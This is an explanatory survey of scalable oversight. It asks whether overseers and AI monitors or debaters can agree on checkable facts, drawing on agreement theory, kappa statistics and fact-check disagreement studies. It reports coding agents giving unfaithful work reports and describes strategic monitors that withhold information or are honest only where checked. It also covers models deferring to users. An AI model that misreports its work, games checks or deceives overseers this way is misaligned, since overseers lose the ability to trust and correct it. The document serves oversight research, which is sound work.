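# Agreement on checkable facts between overseers and the AI systems that monitor or debate for them

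## What is a checkable fact, and what counts as agreeing on one?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a person, or a weaker AI system, can supervise a more capable AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system it supervises, and that the method has to work even where the overseer could not redo the reasoning. Many proposals use more AI systems to help. One system points out problems in another's work, or two systems argue opposite sides in front of a person. These proposals tend to assume that a hard question, broken down far enough, reaches something everyone can check, and that everyone will then give the same answer even if their training was quite different. Whether that is true depends a lot on what "check" and "same answer" mean.

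A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a software developer, might finish a task and report "all tests pass". A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The overseer is the person or AI system that decides whether to accept the work. A monitor is an AI system that reads the agent's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags problems to the overseer. Companies already use monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

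An overseer who gives a verdict after reading an answer, a critique or an argument is acting as a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, usually weaker than both, decides which one won. One debater might argue that all the tests pass and the other that one of them fails. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a person reviewing one model's answer is already in a setup like consultancy.

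### Degrees of checkability

A checkable fact is a claim whose truth the overseer can establish by a procedure it trusts and has the resources to carry out, without relying on the word of the system it oversees. Checkability therefore depends on the overseer, so "all tests pass" is checkable for an engineer with the code and ten minutes to spare but not for a manager reading the report on a phone. Zhang and colleagues drop classical theory's assumption that the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly, because a check that takes an algorithm little computation may still be hard for a person, who gets tired or lacks the expertise.

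Some facts can be checked at a glance. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10, which anyone could confirm by opening the folder and counting.

Other facts take work or tools to check. The overseer can rerun the test suite on a machine it controls, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's report. The amount of work varies with the kind of question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that AI systems gain more from checking answers to Sudoku and similar logic puzzles than from checking factual recall, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the answerer. Checking a random sample can reduce the work, but it can also miss errors. In an example from Zhang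 and colleagues, an organizer checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks one of its *J* requirements, the check catches the conflict with probability 1/*J*, or one time in fifty for a schedule with fifty requirements.

The overseer can check some facts only through an instrument or record that it has to trust. If tests ran on a server that no longer exists and only a log remains, the check is only as reliable as the log. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one agent ran a code checker called Biome and filtered its output, keeping a line that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. It reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error, and also showed that Biome can print the same summary line next to error messages. Another agent reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" based on a genuine health result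 for the older version. Debate also depends on evidence, since two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Irving and colleagues require that the evidence debaters reveal not itself be a lie.

Finally, a given overseer cannot check some facts at all. "The code has no security holes" has a definite answer, but few overseers could establish it. Missing records can also make a fact uncheckable. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims and left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation helps only so far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

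*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead sorts tasks into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable. It likens fully verifiable tasks to problems a computer can solve quickly, and ideally verifiable tasks to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It calls a task unverifiable when people disagree about which outputs are acceptable. This classification leaves out the overseer's budget, which can be too small to check a claim even when the claim is definitely true or false.

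A single report usually mixes these grades. In one case from Yang and colleagues, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the user's request was unfulfilled. In another, two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, although the code skipped a required case that no test covered. An overseer who reran the tests in either case would have confirmed that they passed, and might then have wrongly accepted that the work was complete. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 sampled work reports. They count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so the figure is not a rate of false statements or of lies.

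### Three disagreements that look alike

Suppose the agent reports "all tests pass" and the monitor replies that they do not. At least three different things could be going on.

The agent and the monitor may hold different beliefs. For example, the agent's tests passed before its last edit, but the monitor saw one fail in a later run. They expect different results from another run, so running the tests again would show which of them is right.

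Or they may give different meanings to the same words. The agent counts a skipped test as no failure, while the monitor takes "all" to mean that every test ran and succeeded. Both would predict the same output from a new run, so more evidence about the code will not resolve their disagreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives a measured example. It covers 10,276 cases in which an AI model had changed its answer to match a misleading hint. Automatic classifiers judged whether the model's written reasoning was "faithful", meaning that it acknowledged the hint. One classifier combined text patterns with a panel of AI judges. Another was a single AI judge, which assessed whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer or was only mentioned in passing. Where the hint was a user's or authority's opinion, the combined classifier rated 97.3% of cases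 faithful and the single judge 53.9%. In 883 of these cases only the combined classifier rated the reasoning faithful, and in 2 cases only the single judge did. Random error is unlikely to produce such a lopsided split, which Young attributes to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's report differs from its own belief. For example, the output the agent received shows a failing test, but the agent reports success. The agent and monitor then have the same information and only appear to disagree about the fact. "Belief" here can simply mean information the system demonstrably had. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for deception in AI agents, defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation. Under this definition, what the agent conveys can conflict with either its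 own information or the state of the world, so the definition alone would count some honest mistakes as deception. The tests address this by giving the agent the relevant facts, such as an explicit error message that a file does not exist, and then checking whether the agent claims to have downloaded the file.

When two systems disagree about a fact, a practical way to find out why is to ask both what a specific command will print. If their predictions differ, that suggests they hold different beliefs. If they predict the same output but still give opposite verdicts, they probably interpret the claim differently. A system that deliberately misreports the fact can also misreport its prediction, so catching the deception requires evidence of what the system had seen.

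### Agreement, accuracy and chance

When two parties agree on a true-or-false question, either both are right or both are wrong. The overseer cannot tell which from agreement alone, because agreement means only that the parties' answers match. Measuring accuracy requires comparing those answers with ground truth, the correct answer as determined by an experimenter or an outside check.

Even as a measure of agreement, the raw percentage misleads. Imagine two parties who never look at the question and answer "true" at random 90% of the time. Both answer "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both answer "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of questions while knowing nothing. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

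κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each party uses each answer. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the two guessers, p_o and p_e are both 0.82, so κ is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

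Parties who know a great deal can also reach the same 82% agreement. The table gives κ for four simple pairs. "Independent errors" means that one party's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

| The two parties | Share of claims that are true | Accuracy of each | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "true" at random 90% of the time | 50% | 50% | 82% | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 50% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
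| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
| Both repeat one log that is wrong on a fifth of claims | 50% | 80% | 100% | 1 |

The pair that repeats a faulty log has the highest kappa but is less accurate than the pairs with independent errors. Kappa corrects for the agreement that answer frequencies explain, but not for two systems' tendency to be wrong on the same questions (their error correlation). This is why *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against choosing AI judges by kappa when the ground truth is known, since one can score their verdicts against it.

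The drop from 0.64 to 0.39 is a separate problem. Those parties are exactly as accurate as before, and only the mix of questions has changed. When one answer is very common, parties agree more often by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect becomes evident once the common answer's share passes about 60%. Most of what a monitor reads is presumably fine, so a low κ between two monitors may partly reflect how rare the problems are. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the same warning about AI judges whose verdicts are nearly all the same.

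Percent agreement and κ can differ widely in real data. On hints that offered improperly obtained information, Young's two classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases, close to the rate for the random guessers, and κ was 0.35. Xu and colleagues report that their AI judge matched the combined human verdict on 97% of 100 sampled cases, but they give no κ. Their result still looks safe, because κ would be about 0.83 even if nine in ten cases had carried the same label.

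Chance agreement does not fully explain every published gap between raw agreement and κ. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge; the best judge had raw agreement of 84.9% and a κ of 0.511. But the raw figure leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, and κ apparently keeps them. If the human labels split evenly among the two answers and a tie, as the paper describes, chance agreement is one third, and a κ of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. Roughly half the gap would then come from the missing ties. Another finding, which does not have this problem, shows that a judge can agree with itself and still be systematically wrong. Two judges were almost perfectly consistent when they saw the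 same pairs again (a reliability of at least 0.95), yet each chose the answer in one position on the page more than 60% of the time.

### Why debate and monitoring need agreement at the checkable level

Irving and colleagues let a debate run until it reaches a statement the human can judge correctly, which is signaled by the other debater resigning because it no longer expects to change the human's mind. This requires both debaters to expect the same verdict from the final check. If one says a particular test fails, and both know what the judge will see on running it, the debater defending the false answer has nothing left to argue. A monitor's flag is likewise only a claim by an AI system until the overseer opens the log or reruns the test and finds the failure too. If the overseer and monitor would interpret even that result differently, the overseer must again decide which of them to trust.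 The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* aims for every answer people rely on to trace back to something a human fully understood, with debaters supporting factual claims with evidence such as code the judge can run. The speaker concedes that the approach fails where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises a different worry, that a judge can verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation of it that the AI system chose.

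## Should well-informed parties with different training end up agreeing?

An overseer and a monitor rarely start with the same information. The monitor may have read every line of an agent's log, while the overseer knows what the customer asked for and which server was down last week. If each tells the other what it thinks, their opinions seem likely to move closer. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under strong conditions, the two opinions must end up identical.

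### Aumann's theorem

The theorem is about Bayesian agents, who start with a probability for every possible state of the world and update those probabilities by the rules of probability as they learn things. The two agents must share a common prior, meaning that before either learned anything, they agreed on the probability of every state. They must also report their opinions honestly, and their current opinions about a claim must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Under these conditions, they will give the claim the same probability. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this holds even when neither agent has any idea what sort of evidence the other has, because the common prior also covers what evidence each was likely to receive.

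When two agents first announce their opinions, each announcement gives the other a reason to revise, so the opinions aren't yet common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the agents keep announcing their updated opinions, and the number of possible states is finite, they agree after finitely many rounds.

In a small example of the kind they used, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and a claim that is true only in states 3 and 4. The first party can tell only which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. The second can tell only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each knows which sets the other can tell apart. The true state is 1, so the claim is false, but neither party can know that.

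| Step | Speaker | States the speaker considers possible | Announced probability | States the announcement rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First party | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | Second party | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | First party | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 4 | Second party | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | none |

The first party opens with 1/3 because the claim is true in one of its three possible states. It would also have said 1/3 in states 4, 5 and 6, but 0 in states 7, 8 and 9. The second party had already ruled out those last three states, so it announces 1/2, because the claim is true in two of its four possible states. The first party then repeats 1/3, which gives the second party new information. In state 4, the second party's 1/2 would have ruled out states 5 and 6, and the first party would have been certain and announced 1. The second party therefore rules out state 4 and lowers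 its estimate to 1/3.

The parties have agreed on a reasonable estimate, and the claim is still false. Aaronson deliberately leaves aside whether the agreed number matches reality.

People rarely expect each other to revise their estimates as much as a shared prior implies. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, a bit higher or lower depending on what else he knows. Most people in her place would expect him to move to 10% or 15% out of politeness.

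### How much talk and computation agreement takes

Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 bits, up to a constant factor. This went against his initial suspicion that honest people disagree because the conversation Aumann imagined would take absurdly long. To reach agreement with probability at least 1 − δ, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough, and each can be as short as two bits. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know, so a monitor that has read a million-line log doesn't need a longer conversation than one that has read a single page. The two parties only have to agree on one number, not share all the information behind it.

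Computation is a harder problem, because a true Bayesian keeps a probability for every state, and *n* yes-or-no facts produce 2ⁿ states. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate the Bayesian conversation, adding random noise to their messages to hide small errors. Even a referee with unlimited computing power who saw the agents' knowledge and the transcript could not reliably tell the imitation from the real conversation. The time required does not grow with *n*, but it is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε = 0.1. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates a bound of this type for an easy case, in which two agents share a prior and their estimates need only come within 1/2 of each other half the time. The bound is about 10 to the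 power 10^13.28 computing steps, a number with roughly 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one family of protocols, so agreement might be possible with far less computation.

### When the priors differ

Different training most directly threatens the assumption of a common prior. Suppose that in the nine-state example the second party had started out thinking state 3 twice as likely as any other state, and that both parties know this. Taking turns, they now announce 1/3, 3/5, 1/3 and 1/2. After that, the first party keeps repeating 1/3 and the second keeps repeating 1/2. They still disagree even though they have the same information, which is that the state is 1, 2 or 3.

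Aaronson, drawing on Cowen and Hanson, presents an argument that reasonable agents shouldn't have different priors at all. If two people's priors differ because they went to different schools or had different friends, then they had the same prior before those influences, and the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in experience. This argument accounts for part of the gap between two language models, since a model trained on more medical papers has more information about medicine. But developers also choose different designs and reward different kinds of answers, and a model that became more confident because human raters liked confident answers has learned nothing about the world from that. Measurements are needed to tell how much of the gap comes from these choices, and the next section reports some.

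More evidence resolves a disagreement caused by different priors, provided that neither party had ruled out the truth from the start and both interpret the evidence the same way. In the nine-state example, seeing the actual state would take both parties to 0. Weaker evidence also works. Suppose the overseer assigns a 50% probability to some code being broken and the model assigns 1%. A rerun then produces a failure that, by both parties' estimates, is 1,000 times as likely if the code is broken as if it works. The overseer's probability rises to 99.9% and the model's to 91%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the model's to 99.99%.

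If the model had blamed the first failure on an unreliable test machine, the result would have changed only the overseer's view. Aaronson notes that a full common prior would prevent this difference too, since it would fix how both parties weigh evidence and even how they read an ambiguous sentence. Agreement on a checkable fact requires much less, because the parties can differ on nearly everything else as long as they agree beforehand on what each result of the check would mean.

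Nayebi calculates what it costs to agree without a common prior. In his framework *N* agents, some human and some AI, must reach agreement to within ε on *M* separate objectives. For some objectives and priors, any protocol whatever has to exchange at least on the order of

*M* · *N*² · log(1/ε)

bits. Unlimited intelligence or computing power does not get around this. Nayebi concludes that it is intractable to align AI systems with "all human values", because the number of objectives could be exponentially large.

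For a single fact, the same bound is small, at about 13 bits up to a constant with one objective, two agents and ε = 0.1. A stronger bound applies to protocols in which each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common prior. The number of bits required is then of order *M* · *N*² · (*D*ν + log(1/ε)), where *D* is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the priors are by summing their differences in probability over all states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, so if ν is 0.1, two agents would need something like 420,000 bits for one objective. Both bounds describe the worst case, but they suggest why it helps to argue about the output of one command rather than whether a whole system is acceptable.

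Nayebi also gives upper bounds, which assume that the agents can reach a common prior by exchanging messages. It is hard to see how messages alone could produce a common prior in the altered nine-state example, where the parties have nothing new to tell each other and still disagree. One of them would have to give up its prior, or both would need new evidence.

Commenters on Nayebi's summary post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, debate whether training has already supplied the bits needed for agreement. One side argues that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, doesn't avoid the bound, since the bits have to come from somewhere. The other side accepts this but points out that 30 trillion word-pieces of text come to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, so some bits are far easier to obtain than others. That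 seems a fair reply for ordinary facts, because two models trained on much of the same text should need little conversation about them.

Discussion is less likely to produce agreement about rare events. Nayebi shows that agents who estimate each other's opinions by sampling may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message, where ν is the difference between their priors. If their priors about how often an agent sabotages its work differ by about one part in 100,000, for example, that minimum is around 100,000 samples. He recommends concentrating oversight on the cases where safety is at stake instead of spreading it evenly.

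### A track record in place of a common prior

Common knowledge also requires each party to know what the other would have said had they seen something different. In the nine-state example, 1/3 is informative only because the second party knows that the first would have said 0 in state 7. Aaronson observes that messages are useless between agents who don't know how each other's opinions depend on what they see. An overseer who hears "90%" from an unfamiliar monitor is in roughly that position, but can check how often such claims turned out to be true before.

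In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) build a theory of agreement based on a record of past cases and their outcomes, without assuming a common prior. Two parties work through a long series of cases. In each case, they see different information and take turns announcing the probability that a claim is true, until two successive announcements are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false.

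The parties have to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims it gives 80%, 80% turn out true. Collina and colleagues need a somewhat stronger property that they call conversation calibration. Take all the cases that reached round *k*, and pick out those where the speaker announced *v* just after the other party had announced *v*′. Within each such group the average outcome must equal *v*:

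Σ 1[speaker announces *v*] · 1[other party announced *v*′] · (*v* − *y*) = 0

Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the cases that reached round *k*. A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies this automatically, but a party that is nothing like a Bayesian can also satisfy it.

If both parties are conversation-calibrated and there are enough cases, then on a 1 − δ share of cases they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. The proof tracks squared error, which is the squared gap between an announced probability and the outcome. Suppose the monitor says 50% on a group of cases and the overseer answers 80%. Since the overseer is calibrated, 80% of these claims are true. The monitor's average squared error is 0.25 and the overseer's is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between their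 answers. So when a party's answer differs from the last announcement by at least ε, the average error on those cases falls by at least ε². As long as the parties still differ by that much on more than a δ share of all cases, the average error over all cases falls by at least ε²δ per round. That average starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds. This is a worst-case limit, and a real conversation could be much shorter, but no human overseer would go through 1,000 rounds about one test run. Learning to be calibrated also takes data. When Collina and colleagues account for this, the limit rises to 2/(ε²δ), or 2,000 rounds, and their method needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion here. The limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, when the parties exchange recommended actions,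 such as "accept" and "reject", and stop once each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own.

Checkability matters because it lets the parties learn the outcome. If an overseer can rerun the tests after each conversation, both sides can compare their probabilities with the results and correct them. They can't do this for "the code has no security holes", because nobody tells them whether it is true. If the outcomes come from a faulty log, both parties can become calibrated to the log and agree on its mistakes. The theory also assumes that they eventually learn the outcome of every case, so the conversation only gives the overseer an earlier answer. An overseer who checks only a sample has to assume that the unchecked cases are similar to the checked ones.

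Calibration is easier to ensure for the AI system than for the human overseer. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for keeping any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated against any partner, but a human overseer's calibration remains an assumption.

### Agreeing without pooling what each party knows

Under these conditions, the answer the parties agree on improves on what either first announced, but it can still be much worse than the answer they would reach by pooling their evidence. Aaronson gives an extreme case in which both agents ignore their evidence and answer 1/2, so they agree before exchanging a message.

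In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) prove that the same thing can happen to agents who use their evidence perfectly. In a two-party version of their example, each party holds a random digit, and together they must name the last digit of the sum. Whichever digit a party holds, all ten answers look equally likely to it. The reward for a correct answer is slightly higher when the answer is 0, so both parties recommend 0 immediately and never have a reason to change. They are right one time in ten, but would be right every time if they told each other their digits. Conversation calibration doesn't help, because two parties who each announce a 10% chance that the answer is 0 are perfectly calibrated.

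An overseer and a monitor could exchange opinions and still not know whether a health check covered the version of a service now in use. Suppose the monitor knows only which version was checked, and the overseer knows only which version is running. If neither can tell much from one version number about whether the two match, hearing the other's opinion won't help, but they can settle the question by sharing the numbers.

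Bedaywi and colleagues also show that an early agreement may not last. In another of their games, two parties receive numbers between 1 and *k* that are either equal or one apart, and must decide which. A party with a number in the middle of the range will think "different" more likely, because the number has two possible neighbours, while a party with a number at either end will favour "same". Both may say "different" for many rounds, learning each time only that neither number is at an end of the remaining range, until one of them switches. The expected number of rounds until their answers can no longer change grows in proportion to *k*. If each party instead used one bit to say whether its number was odd or even, both would know the answer immediately.

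Agreement leads to good decisions under certain conditions. The weakest that Bedaywi and colleagues discuss is that whenever the best fixed decision leaves room for improvement, at least one party could do better using only its own information. A dispute that one party can settle by opening a file meets this condition, but the digit game does not. Without any such condition, Bedaywi and colleagues prove only a low minimum score for agents in lasting agreement. If four bits of well-chosen communication could earn a perfect score of 1, these agents are guaranteed only 1/4 on average.

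### Honest reports

Dishonesty does the most damage. In the original nine-state example, suppose the first party lies once, at step 3, by announcing 1 instead of 1/3. The second party concludes that the state must be 4 and also announces 1. They now agree, with full confidence, on a false claim. Only checking the state itself would expose the lie, because the second party has ruled out the true state and won't reconsider it whatever the first party says.

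Nayebi's bounds assume that nobody misreports strategically, and he says that strategic behaviour can only make agreement harder. Collina and colleagues also assume good faith. Once the outcomes are known, their calibration condition detects a party whose stated probabilities are wrong on average, but not one that withholds what it knows. For example, a monitor that knows in every case whether the tests passed could open with the overall pass rate each time and then repeat whatever the overseer says. If the overseer is calibrated, the monitor is calibrated too, and they agree by the third round without the overseer learning anything about the case at hand.

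Aaronson lists defending an opinion for sport, as high-school debaters do, among the ways people escape Aumann's conclusion. Developers train AI debaters to win, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to reach agreement by talking. For debate to work, they only have to agree on what the judge's final check will show.

More outcomes and more shared evidence will reduce the problems that a different prior or an unfamiliar monitor causes for the overseer. They won't reduce the problem of strategic reporting if the extra evidence comes from the system doing the reporting. Even a long record of accurate claims offers limited protection, because a system that can tell which claims the overseer will check can be honest about those and misreport the rest.

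## How often do separately trained models agree on facts?

An overseer needs measurements to know how much separately trained models disagree in practice. One widely discussed figure, from May 2026, is that frontier models (the most capable available) disagree on 67% of real-world fact-checks. Jordanov (2026) obtained it in *Beyond Benchmarks* by giving five AI systems 1,000 claims that users had recently submitted to Lenz. Lenz, the fact-checking company that published the analysis, has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot isn't enough.

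GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro had no web access. The other two systems, Gemini 3 Pro with Google search and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, could search the web. Each system had to label every claim "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". The prompt did not define the labels, and it did not allow explanations or an answer of "I don't know".

All five systems gave the same label on 328 claims and split on the other 672, or 67%. Adding a sixth system could raise that share but not lower it. For an overseer with a single monitor, the more relevant number is how often two systems agree. Pairs gave the same label on 53% to 75% of claims, with an average of about 60%. Jordanov had no ground truth for the claims, so none of these figures measures accuracy.

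### Facts or labels?

Jordanov, posting as kostaj, presented the results on the discussion site Hacker News in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, and many commenters objected to the labels. A statement can be both true and misleading, and a "mostly true" statement is strictly false. The software developer Simon Willison pointed to a claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" for rejected Egyptian visa applications. The systems split between "True" and "Mostly True", which mean nearly the same thing for such a vague claim.

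The published splits allow a rough test of this objection. The systems' labels were at most one step apart on 329 claims, as with "True" and "Mostly True", and two steps apart on another 132. The two-step splits include "True" against "Misleading", and a claim can be both. Overlapping labels might therefore explain up to 461 of the 672 splits, or 69%. They can't easily explain the other 211, 21% of the whole sample, on which one system answered "True" and another "False".

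*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a revised study from August 2026, addressed several of the complaints. It used five labels with short definitions ("True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False"), asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the label, and gave every system web search. The systems were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. Fable 5 returned no valid answer for 145 claims, and an older Claude model answered most of those instead.

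| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Four, undefined | Five, defined |
| Systems with web search | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claims on which the panel split | 67% | 63% |
| Average agreement between two systems | about 60% | about 64% |
| Labels two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| "True" against "False" | 21% | 3% |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement corrected for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two parties. The version used here counts a disagreement between neighbouring labels as smaller than one between distant labels. Krippendorff advises that values below 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

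The panel split almost as often in August as in May, but flat contradictions nearly disappeared. Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers, since the claims and models changed along with the scale. A system that leaned towards "False" also had a softer option in August that it lacked in May. The definitions therefore can't explain all of the drop in contradictions, but the result fits the view that much of the 67% was disagreement about degree. That kind of disagreement remained even with definitions, as 400 of the 632 splits in August were a single step wide. People find such verdicts hard too. Jordanov and colleagues cite a κ of 0.619 between human annotators on AVeriTeC, an established collection of fact-checked claims.

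Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problems with labels, because the model picks an answer instead of a degree of truth. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions. The prompts were fixed and the models' settings removed random variation, so these differences come from the models themselves.

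The percentages probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026. Yang and Wang used existing collections of answers, and the MMLU-Pro collection dates from 2024. Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly can differ on at most 10% of them, since at least one is wrong wherever they differ. The finding that similar scores don't guarantee similar answers should hold for longer.

Agreement also varies widely with the task. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests into standard formats, and every pair reached a κ above 0.9. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), three models labelled the same set of answers from identical prompts, and κ averaged 0.118. They nearly always agreed on one category, but only because all three answered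 "False" almost every time. An overseer would therefore have to measure agreement on the kind of claim the monitor will judge.

### Why the answers differ

The most obvious cause of disagreement is that models learn from different texts. One claim in Jordanov's sample was that people who prefer music with less positive emotional content tend to be more intelligent. Without search, Opus 4.7 answered "Mostly True", GPT-5.4 "Misleading" and Gemini 3 Pro "False". With search, Gemini 3 Pro switched to "True". It may not have learned about the relevant research in training, though one changed answer isn't enough to show that.

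Training data also stops at a cut-off date. On the claim that Donald Trump had said Gulf allies asked him to postpone an attack on Iran, both systems with search answered "True", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro without search answered "False". In the Hacker News discussion, Willison pointed to a claim about a Ukrainian drone attack on Moscow on May 18, 2026, and argued that the only correct answer for a model without search was that it couldn't verify the claim. The prompt didn't allow that answer, so the models had to guess, and they split between "True" and "False". The published totals don't show how many of the 211 contradictions arose this way. It could be a large share, and such a contradiction is weak evidence of whether the models would disagree if given the same news report.

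The same model can give different answers with and without search. Gemini 3 Pro's labels matched on only 75% of claims, though some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which Jordanov did not measure. Search also doesn't reliably make different systems agree more. The two systems with search agreed on 58% of claims, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro without search agreed on 65%.

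One of the disputed claims was that the 2024 SDG Gender Index, published by Equal Measures 2030, comes with a downloadable dataset containing a field called "required annual change". Anyone could check this by downloading the file. In May, the three systems without search answered "True" or "Mostly True", and the two with search answered "False". In August, all five systems had search, and their answers to the same claim ranged from "False" to "True". A system with web search may be able to find the file, but it won't necessarily open it. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, likewise found only moderate gains from search on more than 6,000 political claims, although professional fact-checks of those claims were available on the web.

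Models also differ in how readily they give definite answers. Developers shape this in post-training, when they reward some styles of answer over others. In May, Opus 4.7 used one of the two middle labels on 45% of claims and Gemini 3 Pro on 6%. For the claim that all almonds grow in California, every system answered "False" except Opus 4.7, which chose "Misleading". kostaj's interpretation is that Gemini is "calibrated to be confident and Opus to be careful". That is plausible, but nobody has tested whether post-training is the cause. The gap limits agreement regardless of the systems' factual knowledge, because a panel that includes Gemini 3 Pro can't unanimously choose a middle label on more than 6% of claims.

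An overseer also can't assume that a confidence rating of 9 from one system means the same as a 9 from another. The August systems rated their certainty from 1 to 10, and their averages ranged from 8.2 for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5 for Gemini. The ratings are more useful taken together. The five systems' labels were two or more steps apart on 3% of claims where all five gave a 9 or 10, and on 54% of claims where at least one gave a 6 or lower.

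Post-training can also make a model defer to the user. Yang and Wang suggest that the habits that make models agreeable may affect their answers in ways standard tests miss, but they don't measure this. The Lenz figures can't measure it either, because Lenz rewrites each claim in neutral language and removes any sign of what the user believes. Models did defer to users in Young's study, where some of the misleading hints they followed were users' opinions. If an overseer asks "the tests passed, didn't they?", a deferential monitor and a stubborn one could answer differently after reading the same log. Asking "how many tests failed?" gives them less of an opinion to defer to.

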